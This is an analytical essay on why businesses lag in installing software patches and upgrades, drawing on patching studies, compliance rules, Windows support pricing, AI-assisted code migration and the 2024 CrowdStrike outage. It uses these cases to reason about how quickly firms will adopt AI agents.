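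Hologic has validated more than a hundred patches for the same workstation, but all of them leave it on the 2016 edition of Windows. The company treats .NET, a Microsoft component that many programs rely on, the same way. For example, users may install a security update for .NET 8.0 only if the workstation already has an earlier release of .NET 8.0. A patch takes about a month to pass Hologic's checks, but the workstation has not received a newer version of Windows in ten years.

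### Why 132 patching tasks ran late

The Australian agency had outsourced patching of its 1,500 servers to an American multinational. Dissanayake and colleagues analysed the two organisations' meeting records from October 2016 to May 2021 and observed 66 of the meetings. They checked each task against the agency's time limits, which allowed two days to fetch a new patch, the rest of the first week to assess it, the second week to test it and two more weeks to install it.

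The researchers excluded 43 of the 232 closed tasks because of problems such as duplication or a missing end date. Of the remaining 189, 132 (about 70%) were late. The researchers counted 417 instances of nine kinds of reason for these delays, or about three per late task.

| Reason for delay | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination | 24.9% | A hospital doesn't reply to a proposed time for patching |
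| Late information | 16.8% | A team is slow to send its server details |
| Complex or faulty patches | 13.7% | A patch conflicts with an old clinical system |
| Work that needs an expert | 13.4% | Staff have to patch a critical server by hand |
| Lack of staff, equipment or time | 9.6% | The person responsible is on leave |
| Policies and schedules | 7.4% | The organisation bans changes from mid-November to early December |
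| Services that must stay on | 6.0% | A patch needs several restarts, which don't fit into four hours |
| Limited tools | 4.6% | A scan misses a vulnerability |

Poor planning and execution makes up the small remainder.

These results only partly support the premise that testing, compliance and approval cause the delay. The study includes slow approval by the organisation's own management under "policies and schedules", a category that accounts for 7.4% of instances. The true share for approval is higher, because the study counts a hospital's slow consent to an outage as poor coordination. But much of the table describes people waiting for a reply, a document or a colleague, so many of the agency's patches would still have been late without any formal approvals.

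The shares measure how often each reason came up, not how long the delays lasted. Installation accounted for 54% of the late tasks and testing for only 15%. But testing delays were among the longest, averaging 3.6 months, the same as delays in assessing which patches a system needed.

The study has two other weaknesses as a guide to businesses in general. The researchers looked for causes of delay only in the late tasks, so some of the same problems may have been just as common in tasks that finished on time. Also, one organisation patched another's servers, which took more coordination than most arrangements need. Dissanayake and colleagues expect slow management approval to matter less in a small organisation with a single team.

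The agency could also move faster when it had to. Its policy was to install the most urgent patches within 48 hours and leave the others for the next monthly round. Bondar and Assal (2026) found a similar attitude when they interviewed seven administrators for *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it*. The administrators disliked complicated fixes and generally weighed drawbacks against benefits, but the drawbacks seemed negligible to them when the danger looked serious enough. How long a change takes therefore depends partly on how much the firm wants it. That weakens the comparison with AI, because a firm may want a capable agent much more than a new version of Windows.

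### Patch times across 28,000 enterprises

Kotzias and colleagues give a much broader picture, though with less detail about causes. Using data from customers of the security company Symantec between 2015 and 2017, they measured how long patches for 12 desktop programs took after release to reach half, and then 90%, of the vulnerable machines. They did the same for 112 server programs, using internet scans.

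| Software | Days to patch 50% | Days to patch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 18 | 78 |
| Internet Explorer | 47 | 138 |
| Java runtime | 56 | 141 |
| Adobe Reader | 78 | 234 |
| Windows Media Player | 147 | 314 |
| Average of 12 desktop programs | 67 | 200 |
| Average of 112 server programs | 56 | 282 |

If the same share of the remaining unpatched machines got a patch each day, reaching 90% would take about 3.3 times as long as reaching half. The ratio is 3.0 for desktop programs, which is close to that pattern, and 5.0 for servers. Firms therefore patch many servers promptly and leave a minority unpatched for a long time. Kotzias and colleagues suggest that server programs lag because they lack automatic updates.

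These times also understate the delay, because the researchers left out desktop machines that never got a given patch. Among servers, 1.5 million of the 17.9 million with a known vulnerability received no upgrade during the scan period.

Patches still spread much faster than new versions. Half the desktop machines were patched within 67 days, an exit rate of about 27% a month, compared with about 10% for Windows 10 after its support ended. Among the firms in the same study, desktop patches took an average of under seven months to reach 90% of machines, while Windows 10, released in July 2015, was on only about 20% of machines at the end of 2017. The right precedent for the spread of AI therefore depends on the kind of change. An AI supplier's small correction to a model resembles a patch, while a move to a model that behaves differently resembles a version upgrade.

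Patching speed varied widely between enterprises. Among those with at least 1,000 machines, the ten fastest patched 90% of their machines in less than ten days on average, and the slowest took about 500 days. A firm's industry was a poor predictor of its speed. The fastest firm, at five days, was in hotels, restaurants and leisure, while one of the slowest was in capital markets, which ranked fifth best among industries overall.

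Administrators give a more flattering account. In a 2018 survey of 67 administrators for *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*, 30 said they had an update on all their systems within a week of its release, and only nine said it took more than a month. Most respondents answered through Twitter, Reddit and specialist forums, and people who discuss updates there are probably more diligent than average. They may also have had a typical update in mind and forgotten any servers that staff are afraid to restart.

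That survey also helps separate formal procedure from other causes of delay. About 58% of administrators at firms with more than 250 employees had a written update process, compared with 26% at smaller firms. But large and small firms did not differ significantly in how often they faced obstacles such as downtime, stability problems and broken dependencies. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result fits the Windows 10 figures, in which small businesses were slower than large ones.

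### Rules that slow changes and rules that force them

Firms that handle payment cards have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. Its rule on changes to live systems, which WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* reproduces, asks for:

- the reason for the change and a description of it
- a record of its effect on security
- documented approval by authorised parties
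- tests to check that it doesn't harm security
- a procedure for dealing with failure and returning to a secure state

Programs that a firm has written or commissioned need further tests. According to WithPCI, neighbouring rules require firms to keep test systems separate from live ones and to confirm after any significant change that they still meet the whole standard. A shop that moves its tills to a new version of Windows therefore has a lot to document. But the rule on changes requires approval by "authorized parties", whom the firm can choose, and doesn't mention a board or a meeting.

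PCI DSS also pushes firms to update. They must install patches for critical security holes within a month of release. At least once a year, they must check whether suppliers still provide security fixes for the technology they use, and senior management must approve a plan for dealing with anything outdated. The standard doesn't ban old versions outright, but a firm can't install a fix that its supplier has stopped making, so an unsupported version becomes steadily harder to defend to an auditor.

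Dochy's comments to Computer Weekly suggest this pressure does get firms to upgrade. He said small businesses face less of it and are less likely to have insurance that requires current software, so they have less reason to leave Windows 10. If he is right, compliance is one reason large firms upgraded sooner, and more regulation doesn't always lengthen the lag.

Companies that make medical devices in the United States have to validate the software they use in production and in their quality systems. In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on how to do this, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*. The FDA advises manufacturers to test software rigorously if its failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe. For lower-risk software, they can use informal tests without a detailed script, keep a shorter record, and rely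 partly on work the supplier has already done.

The guidance reduces the work that some upgrades require. A manufacturer that replaces its system for tracking staff training, for example, may no longer need a thick file of screenshots to prove that each button works. But manufacturers still have to validate the software, and the guidance doesn't cover software that is part of a medical device, so it would not shorten Hologic's checks on patches for InSight.

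### Whether approval boards are worth the delay

A *change advisory board* is a group of people, often managers and senior technical staff, who review changes that other teams propose. *Streamlining change approval*, by DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations develop and run software, reports that approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team was associated with worse software delivery. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Its explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier than small ones.

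Earlier surveys gave similar results. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used data from 2014 to 2017 and found no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

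These are correlations, and they could hide a real benefit. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing programs, notes that firms sometimes set up a board after a series of failures. If boards are most common where systems are fragile, the firms that have them would otherwise have more failures than the rest, so an equal failure rate could mean that the boards help. DORA's recommended alternative, review by a colleague while a program is being written, also suits some changes better than others. A hospital that installs Windows 11 didn't write it and can't review Microsoft's work as it is written.

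The case for formal control is stronger in finance, where a failed change can lock customers out of their accounts. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed how firms managed technology changes in 2019 and found that failed changes caused a quarter of the most serious incidents. Changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, reports that firms with longer-established governance arrangements also tended to have higher success rates.

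However, the FCA questioned whether boards deserved the credit. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes that the regulator examined, and that at some firms the board had not rejected any. The boards may still have been useful, because a team that expects questions may test more carefully or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. But if a board never rejects a change, this indirect effect is most of the benefit the firm gets from the delay.

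Boards that concentrate on major changes also miss most of the problems. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. But major changes were much less common and caused only about 2,600 of the roughly 13,800 incidents, so a board that reviewed only major changes and caught every problem in them would have prevented less than a fifth of incidents. Emergency changes, which firms usually approve by a shorter route, led to incidents 1.5% of the time. The FCA thought firms might be more alert to the risks in an emergency. Many of these changes may also have been small, so the figure doesn't show that firms could safely approve all changes as quickly.

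The FCA's findings and DORA's are easier to reconcile if we distinguish governance from boards. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management went with systems being up and running much more of the time. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no such correlation. DORA also argues that review by a colleague can satisfy the common regulatory requirement that nobody approve their own change. It would keep boards for coordinating teams and for decisions that involve a business trade-off. A routine monthly patch usually doesn't involve one, but moving a hospital to Windows 11 does, because somebody has to decide which wards lose their computers and when.

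Long approvals are also becoming more dangerous. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers exploit a security hole very soon after it is disclosed, which leaves firms less time to install the fix. It recommends that firms set a target time for installing critical patches on every affected machine, measure how long installation takes, and work out which safeguards are essential and which are bureaucratic inertia. An approval board that has never rejected a change would be a good safeguard to review first.

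## Why firms wait, and what makes them stop waiting

Many firms would upgrade late even if approval were quick, because waiting gets them a corrected version that their other suppliers have already tested. Waiting also has disadvantages, which can grow suddenly, for instance when the supplier stops fixing security holes in the old version.

### A formula for the decision

Suppose a firm is choosing between upgrading now and upgrading in a year. It should upgrade now if

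B + C > F + M + pK

The left side is the gain from having the new version sooner, and the right side is the saving from waiting.

- B is what the new version's improvements are worth to the firm over the year.
- C is the cost of staying on the old version for the year, such as fees for extended support and a higher risk of attack.
- F is the expected loss from early faults that the supplier will have fixed a year from now.
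- M is the amount by which the migration will get cheaper over the year, including interest on the money the firm hasn't spent yet.
- K is the cost of one migration, and p is the chance that waiting lets the firm skip one. A firm that went straight from SQL Server 2016 to the 2022 version skipped two releases and saved two migrations.

A firm can repeat the comparison every year, so a series of sensible one-year delays can add up to a long lag.

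For routine upgrades, B is often small. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI assistant saves 4500 years of development time* reports that teams tend to put off updates to core software because the updates add no features and users barely notice them. Firms also commonly worry about F. In SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Still on Over 40% of Devices* (2025), Jon Abbott, head of the security company ThreatAware, said some organisations were delaying Windows 11 until they were confident critical systems would run smoothly on it.

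### Ten thousand PCs on Windows 10

Most of these terms are guesses, but Microsoft set a price for part of C. After it ended general support for Windows 10 in October 2025, businesses could buy security updates for up to three more years. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals subscription pricing for using Windows 10 beyond 2025* (2024) gives the price for each year.

| Year of extended support | Price per PC | Price for 10,000 PCs |
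|---|---|---|
| First | $61 | $610,000 |
| Second | $122 | $1,220,000 |
| Third | $244 | $2,440,000 |
| All three | $427 | $4,270,000 |

Three years of extended security updates for Windows 7 cost $175 per PC, according to ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate*. Firms can't save money by joining the Windows 10 program late. A firm that joins in the second year must also pay for the first, according to IT Brew's *Want extended security updates for Windows 10?* (2025), so it would pay $183 per PC despite having gone a year without updates.

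To use the formula, we have to invent the other numbers. Suppose moving a PC to Windows 11 costs $150 in testing and labour, and Windows 11 is worth an extra $20 a year to the firm. Suppose also that waiting a year avoids $5 of early faults, makes the migration $15 cheaper and gives a 5% chance of skipping a release, which is worth $7.50.

| PC | Gain from upgrading now (B + C) | Saving from waiting (F + M + pK) | Better choice |
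|---|---|---|---|
| Office PC in October 2024 | $20 | $27.50 | Wait |
| Office PC in October 2025 | $20 + $61 = $81 | $27.50 | Upgrade |
| Office PC in October 2025 that the firm will replace within a year | $81 | $155 | Wait |
| School PC in October 2025 | $20 + $1 = $21 | $27.50 | Wait |

The first two rows describe the same PC. Staying on Windows 10 became more expensive between them, though Windows 11 didn't improve. The real exit rate also rose around the deadline, which fits the formula but doesn't show how much of the rise came from the fee and how much from fear of attack.

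In the third row, the replacement PC will arrive with Windows 11 installed, so by waiting the firm avoids the whole $150 migration cost. If this applies to 2,000 of its 10,000 PCs, the firm should upgrade the other 8,000 and pay $122,000 to protect the 2,000 for a year. This would save it about $148,000 compared with upgrading everything at once. A firm can therefore have a fifth of its PCs on an old version because it planned well.

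Schools pay much less for the same updates. Directions on Microsoft (2024) reports a price of $1 per device in the first year, doubling each year. A school district with 10,000 PCs would pay $70,000 over three years, while a business with the same number would pay $4.27 million. Microsoft also charges nothing extra for Windows 10 machines that run in its own cloud, according to Neowin's *Microsoft shares updated Windows 10 paid extended support program details*. A supplier's prices can therefore lengthen the lag for some customers and shorten it for others.

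The second-year price took effect in October 2026. A week earlier, *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) attributed a new round of switching mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10. Some PCs would be worth leaving on Windows 10 even at the third-year price of $244. For example, if a scanner's manufacturer is about to certify Windows 11, and upgrading the attached PC before then would cost an extra $300, it is cheaper to pay the fee and wait.

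### Co-invention

Installing the software is only part of the cost of a bigger change. An insurer that replaced its mainframe in 1992 might also have had to rewrite its claims programs, retrain its clerks and divide up their work differently. Bresnahan and Greenstein use the term *co-invention* for the work a customer must do on its own processes and systems before it benefits from a new technology (*Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, 1996).

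The two economists studied the move from mainframes to client/server systems. Mainframes were large central computers that ran most of an organisation's programs. Client/server systems split that work between desktop PCs and smaller central machines called servers. Technologists in the late 1980s expected organisations to switch quickly, because the new systems promised a mainframe's power with a PC's ease of use.

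Bresnahan and Greenstein used annual surveys through 1994 to follow 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989. These sites made up close to 60% of the country's users of large systems. People disagreed about what counted as a client/server system, so the economists used hardware to measure the switch from mainframes. A site started to switch when its server capacity rose above its 1988 level, and finished when it removed its last mainframe. By this measure, 7,515 sites (60%) started, but only 1,857 (15%) finished. Another 2,549 sites dropped out of the surveys, and some of those may have finished later.

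The economists tested which sites moved first, using the software each site ran in 1989 as a sign of how complicated its computing was. Sites that mainly did scientific calculations started earliest. Sites that had written their own programs to connect many users to shared databases started late, with an expected wait more than a quarter longer. The fastest industries, which accounted for about 20% of sites, were mostly based on science and engineering, while the slowest, which accounted for about 45%, included banks, insurers and local governments.

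Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude that complicated sites were the last to move off their mainframes because reorganising was so hard for them, even though they had the most to gain, at least in the long run. One popular theory had predicted that these sites would move first, because they had the most trouble with their mainframes.

The formula shows why this can be rational. A laboratory that would gain $1 million a year from switching, and would save $500,000 by waiting a year for better tools, should switch now. A bank that would gain $3 million a year should still wait if a year's delay would save it $4 million by letting it buy programs that it would otherwise have to write.

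The study's weak point is that it doesn't directly measure how much each site stood to gain from switching. Early client/server systems were less reliable than mainframes, and an insurer needs reliability more than a laboratory does. Some complicated sites may have waited because they had less to gain at the time. Bresnahan and Greenstein acknowledge that neither kind of system was better at everything, but they can't fully separate a low benefit from a high cost with their data.

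The study is also evidence against the idea that IT staff delayed the switch to protect their jobs. At complicated sites, having more home-written software predicted a later start but not a later finish, and staff protecting their jobs would probably have delayed both. Bresnahan and Greenstein weakly prefer the explanation that staff needed time to learn how to rewrite their programs.

Close ties to a mainframe manufacturer likewise delayed the start more than the finish. Third-party software that ran on only one kind of mainframe did delay the finish, because many of its vendors were small and didn't find it worthwhile to rewrite their products for the new systems. The hospital waiting for its equipment supplier to certify Windows 11 has a similar problem.

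Bresnahan expected firms to take longer to benefit from computers than they had from electric motors. Factories gained from electricity once they replaced a single central steam engine with small motors around the building, which let them arrange machines in the order the work was done. But office work is more varied than factory work, so organisations can copy less from each other. Bresnahan told Stanford News in 1996 that making airplanes has more in common with making bicycles than Wal-Mart has with Stanford.

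Unlike most new versions of Windows, an AI agent can change how people work. Co-invention, the work of adapting a technology and a firm's processes to each other, is therefore a better guide to when a firm will adopt its first agent than the price of Windows support is.

### Fast adoption under pressure

If the formula is roughly right, a firm's upgrade lag changes with its circumstances. The same firm should move slowly when the benefit is small and the migration is hard, and quickly when a deadline is close or the old way stops working.

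The spring of 2020 was an extreme test. Zoom said its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020. Schools and families account for some of that growth, so it doesn't measure business adoption alone. Many offices had closed, and the alternative to a video meeting was often no meeting at all, so B was very large. K was small, because people could join by clicking a link.

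Companies made this change in weeks, although many still had databases from 2012. But it was an easy case. People held the same meetings as before, so firms needed little co-invention to get started.

Log4j shows that pressure alone may not be enough to make firms upgrade. Many Java programs use this free component to record their activity. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious security flaw in Log4j, and attackers began exploiting it almost immediately. On 17 December the US government's cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies six days to fix, shield or disconnect affected systems that accepted data from the internet.

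Agencies didn't necessarily meet that deadline. The following summer, a federal review board predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer. Firms had strong reasons to install the fix, but many copies were inside products from other suppliers and had to be found first. Even when a large benefit leads many firms to upgrade quickly, others can take years if the migration is difficult.

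### AI-assisted migration

AI can reduce the work of migration, and the clearest example is Amazon's move to Java 17. In an August 2024 statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's AI coding tool had cut the average upgrade from a typical 50 developer-days to a few hours. He said Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, and that its developers had accepted 79% of the AI's proposed changes without further edits.

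Java 17 had been out for almost three years by then, and Java 21 for almost one. Amazon had been as slow to upgrade as many of its customers, and it sped up when upgrading took less work.

Jassy also said the tool had saved 4,500 developer-years. Amazon estimated this figure without timing the work. AWS, the Amazon cloud division that sells the tool, explains in *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* that it counted the components it had migrated and assumed that each would have taken a developer a day or more by hand. Without the tool, Amazon might have left many of those programs on Java 8, so the tool didn't necessarily save all of that time.

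Amazon may have waited because upgrading by hand would have taken years to pay for itself. AWS says programs run more efficiently on Java 17, and that the upgrades save $260 million a year in servers. If a developer-year costs $200,000 (an assumed figure), upgrading by hand would have cost $900 million, which would have taken about three and a half years to recover. If each program took only a few hours to upgrade, the savings would have covered the cost within weeks.

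Writing code is only part of the work in a migration. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Google's advertising business, where identification numbers were about to outgrow the space that programs allowed for them. Programmers had to find and change tens of thousands of places in the code. AI wrote 80% of the code modifications that Google adopted, but the engineers estimated that the total time, including review and release, fell by 50%.

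*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 migrations of the same kind, which three developers carried out over a year. AI generated 74% of the code changes, although people then edited about half of those. The developers again estimated that they had saved half their time, but nobody timed them, and they had helped to shape the tool. The two reports also share authors and cover closely related work, so they don't confirm each other independently.

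| Source | Work | AI's share of the code | Effect on total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolov and colleagues | Longer identification numbers | 80% of modifications | 50% less, by the engineers' estimate |
| Ziftci and colleagues | 39 migrations of the same kind | 74% of changes, some later edited by people | 50% less, by the developers' estimate |
| AWS and Jassy | Upgrades to Java 17 | 79% of AI changes accepted unedited | 50 days to a few hours, by Amazon's estimate |

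The gap between 80% and 50% arises because writing code is only part of a migration. If writing takes a share w of the total time and AI makes it k times as fast, the share of time saved is

w × (1 − 1/k)

If writing code takes 60% of the time spent on a software project, making it ten times as fast saves 54% of the total. Making it a hundred times as fast saves 59%, and no AI programmer could save more than 60%. To save more, a firm has to speed up testing, review and release as well.

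Google ran into this limit. In another project, Nikolov and colleagues used AI to convert 5,359 old test files in three months. Engineers couldn't review the changes as quickly as the AI produced them, so the team limited how many it generated each week. In the study by Ziftci and colleagues, two of the 39 migrations accounted for roughly half of all the edits. These two affected so many teams that Google released them slowly and watched for problems, and the AI tool didn't speed up their release.

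Most businesses have older and less tidy software than Google. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) tests an agent, Claude Code running the Opus 4.6 model, on a program that shopping malls use to manage their bills and purchases. The program is written in Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The agent rewrote 12 features in a modern language, taking about five minutes for each.

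| Complexity of the feature | Match with the original's behaviour | Average AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 81% | |
| High | 47% | $10.28 |

A purchase system that follows only half of its approval rules is useless, so people would have to do most of the checking and much of the repair on the hardest features. But the agent had only one attempt and no human feedback, and newer Claude models have come out since. A team that corrected the agent's mistakes and let it try again would get better results. Even as scores improve, agents may continue to handle simple features better than complex ones. If so, AI will first speed up the migrations that were already easiest, and complicated organisations will again be the last to migrate.

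AI is also starting to help with testing. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes agents that translate programs into Java from COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still use. The method compares the two programs' behaviour, and the agents correct the new one until it matches the old. This suits migrations that users shouldn't notice, but it is less useful when the new version is meant to behave differently, because somebody must then decide which differences are acceptable.

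*MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 5,102 code repositories collected by Amazon researchers, has made it easier to compare how well AI tools move programs from Java 8 to Java 17 or 21.

All of this helps most with programs whose code the firm controls. A hospital can't ask an agent to rewrite the software on its imaging workstation, because the manufacturer owns that software and has to validate the change.

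The prospect of cheaper migration could lengthen the lag for a while. A fall in K makes upgrading easier to justify, but if a firm expects AI to make migrations much cheaper next year, M rises, and so does the reward for waiting. A bank with a COBOL system might sensibly put off migrating it in 2026, even if AI could already do half the work.

### AI-found flaws and the testing queue

AI also makes it riskier to run software without current patches. On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 security flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). In all of 2020, its previous record year, it fixed 1,261. September's batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the usual number. Microsoft credits large language models for the volume of discoveries.

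In the formula, the discovery of so many flaws raises C for any machine that no longer gets patches, but much less for an old version that still gets them. *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) also reports that only one of the flaws Microsoft fixed in October was already under attack, and Krebs notes that this flaw affected both Windows 10 and Windows 11. A firm that had paid for extended support could fix it without upgrading. The surge therefore gives firms a strong reason to install patches quickly and a weaker one to move to new versions.

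More patches also mean more testing. Krebs describes extra strain on corporate security teams, which often have to check that each update won't cause problems for other software. Suppose an IT team can test 20 updates a month. It keeps up if suppliers send 18, but if they send 25, the backlog grows by five a month. After six months there are 30 updates in the queue, and a new one waits about six weeks for testing.

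The number of updates grows more slowly than the number of flaws, because Microsoft puts many fixes into one package. Hologic's patch list for July 2026 had only two entries. But a package that changes more of Windows is more likely to break something, and when it does, the cause is harder to find.

Teams can fix the most dangerous flaws sooner by testing those fixes first. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs that so far in 2026, only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by then. Reguly advised firms to start with the 26.

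That advice has limits because the catalogue lists only attacks that somebody has noticed, and a firm usually can't install one fix from a Windows package without the others. Attackers can also study a new patch to learn what it repairs, so a flaw that was harmless when the patch came out may be dangerous within days.

It is unclear whether firms have begun to patch faster. Krebs's figures are for fixes Microsoft released, and firms may take weeks or months to install them. If teams do put urgent fixes first, routine fixes would wait longer, so the average delay could grow even as firms become safer.

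## Updates that the supplier controls, from web software to hosted AI models

A firm can keep running SQL Server 2016 until it has time to replace it, because the program is on the firm's own machines. When software runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier installs each new version, usually for every customer within a few weeks.

Salesforce, which sells software for tracking customers and sales, publishes three major releases a year on dates it announces well in advance. Customers can't skip a release, but they typically get four to six weeks to try it in a sandbox, a copy of their own Salesforce system, before it reaches the system their staff use. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, gives customers a similar preview before each of its two main releases a year.

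A hospital that tests Windows 11 can postpone the upgrade if something fails, but a Salesforce customer can't postpone a release, so it tests during the preview window to find what it has to repair. If a firm finds on the last day of the preview that the release breaks its form for approving discounts, it still has to fix the form. Its change board can decide who does the testing, but it has no installation to approve. Salesforce spreads each release over several weekends, so some customers get it before others, but the firm can't wait a month for them to find the faults.

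As a result, Salesforce customers use a version that is never more than about five months old, while the average SQL Server database runs a version released six years ago.

Some lag remains even when the supplier controls updates. Many new Salesforce features stay off until an administrator turns them on. Customers also write their own programs that exchange data with Salesforce through numbered versions of its programming interface, and Salesforce keeps old versions working for years. It did not shut off the versions from 2011 to 2014 until the summer of 2025. Until then, a firm on the newest release could still depend on a program written for the 2014 interface to link Salesforce to its billing system.

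### Slow channels for business customers

Suppliers that tried to speed up updates for everyone have sometimes had to slow them down again for businesses.

In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks. Each version stopped getting security fixes when the next one came out, so an IT department that needed two months to test a version would finish after its fixes had stopped. After organisations complained, Mozilla introduced the Extended Support Release in January 2012. Each such release got security fixes but no new features for about a year, and organisations had roughly three months to move to the next one.

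In 2021 Google shortened the interval between major versions of its Chrome browser from six weeks to four. At the same time, it let organisations that managed their employees' browsers choose an extended channel, with a major version every eight weeks and security fixes in between.

Microsoft later relaxed its update schedule further. By 2017 it had settled on two large Windows 10 updates a year, each with 18 months of support. A firm that took a year to test and install one had six months of support left before it needed another. Microsoft extended support for the autumn updates to 30 months for enterprise and education customers in 2018, and cut the large updates to one a year in 2021. Helm (2025) reports in *Windows 11 25H2* that the autumn 2025 version has 24 months of support for the Pro edition and 36 months for the Enterprise and Education editions.

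| Software | Standard terms | Slower terms for organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, from 2012 | A new version every 6 weeks | About a year on one version |
| Chrome, from 2021 | A major version every 4 weeks | A major version every 8 weeks |
| Windows 11, 2025 version | 24 months of support | 36 months of support |

With 36 months of support and one release a year, an enterprise could in theory install every third version of Windows 11. But it would have only days to switch, because support for the 2022 version ended in October 2025, just as the 2025 version came out. Installing every second version is more realistic because it leaves about a year for the move.

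In all three cases, businesses won the right to delay new features while still getting security patches, but that right expires. Microsoft's *90-Day Reminder* (2026) told customers in July that the 2016 long-term edition of Windows 10 would stop getting updates on 13 October. Hologic's imaging workstation had stayed on that edition for a decade. Microsoft recommended moving to the 2024 long-term edition of Windows 11 and offered extended security updates to organisations that needed more time.

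Business customers have therefore been able to get slower updates when enough of them objected strongly, but a slower update channel only delays the supplier's changes.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updated Falcon both by releasing new versions of the program and by sending out small content files with rules for recognising new kinds of attack.

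CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could run the latest version of the program on some machines and keep others one or two versions behind. That setting didn't apply to the content files. According to IT Brew (2024), the company released 10 to 12 updates to these files a day and sent them to all customers "in one session".

The preliminary review and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) together give the sequence of events:

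1. On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the program, which could handle a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the program's code supplied only 20.
2. On 5 March the new type passed a stress test, and CrowdStrike sent out the first rule that used it. Three more followed in April. All four accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to look at it, and nothing went wrong.
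3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules. One of them required a particular value for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's checking tool worked from the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and passed the file.
4. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. It read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.
5. At 05:27 UTC CrowdStrike withdrew the file. Computers that had been switched off or offline for those 78 minutes were unharmed.

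About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, according to a hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024). Withdrawing the file didn't repair them, and at first somebody had to fix each one by hand. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online a week later.

Staying a version or two behind on the program didn't necessarily protect customers. The fault had been in the program since February, and any machine with version 7.11 or later could crash. A customer could have tested version 7.11 for months without finding the problem, because the rule that triggered it didn't exist until July.

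A short delay for the content file itself would have worked much better. If a firm had been set to receive the file two hours after everybody else, CrowdStrike would have withdrawn it before it arrived.

An approval board could not have supplied that delay by reviewing each file, since 10 to 12 files a day is about 4,000 a year. Waiting also carries a risk, because Falcon uses the files to recognise attacks that are already happening. A firm can avoid most of this difficulty with an automatic delay, which sends each file to a few test machines first and to the rest some hours later, without needing the board's approval each time.

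CrowdStrike's changes after the failure were mostly of this kind. It now tests content files on its own machines, then releases them to one group of customers at a time, checking for crashes before moving to the next. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told the House committee that customers could choose to be early adopters, take the files at general release, wait longer, or refuse them. CrowdStrike can't override that choice. Meyers suggested the early setting for test machines and a later one for critical systems, but warned that delaying updates leaves a machine with older information about threats.

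CrowdStrike also fixed the fault itself by adding a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It began to test each new rule inside the program that would use it. According to the written *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), the company hired two outside firms to review its code and release process.

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike classed its content files as configuration data rather than code, so they didn't go through the staged releases used for new versions of the program. Meyers told the committee that the company now treats content files as code, which he didn't believe was standard in the industry. The old distinction was technically correct, but a content file could still crash an airline's check-in computers.

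A firm's change control delays an update only if the firm's rules, or its supplier's, count it as a change. A bank with a strict approval board, a good test laboratory and a policy of staying two versions behind could still have received the faulty file within the same 78 minutes as everyone else.

The same gap can occur with AI. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* notes that a change to a model, to its instructions or to how an application finds documents for it can alter cost, speed and failure rates without any obvious change to the code. If a firm's rules require a review only for new model names, the supplier can rewrite a safety filter or a chat product's standing instructions without triggering one. An agent that learns on the job would also change without getting a new name.

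### How quickly customers move to new models

Suppliers of hosted models usually sell versions labeled by date, so a customer that has built an application on one version can keep using it after a newer model comes out, until the supplier retires the old version.

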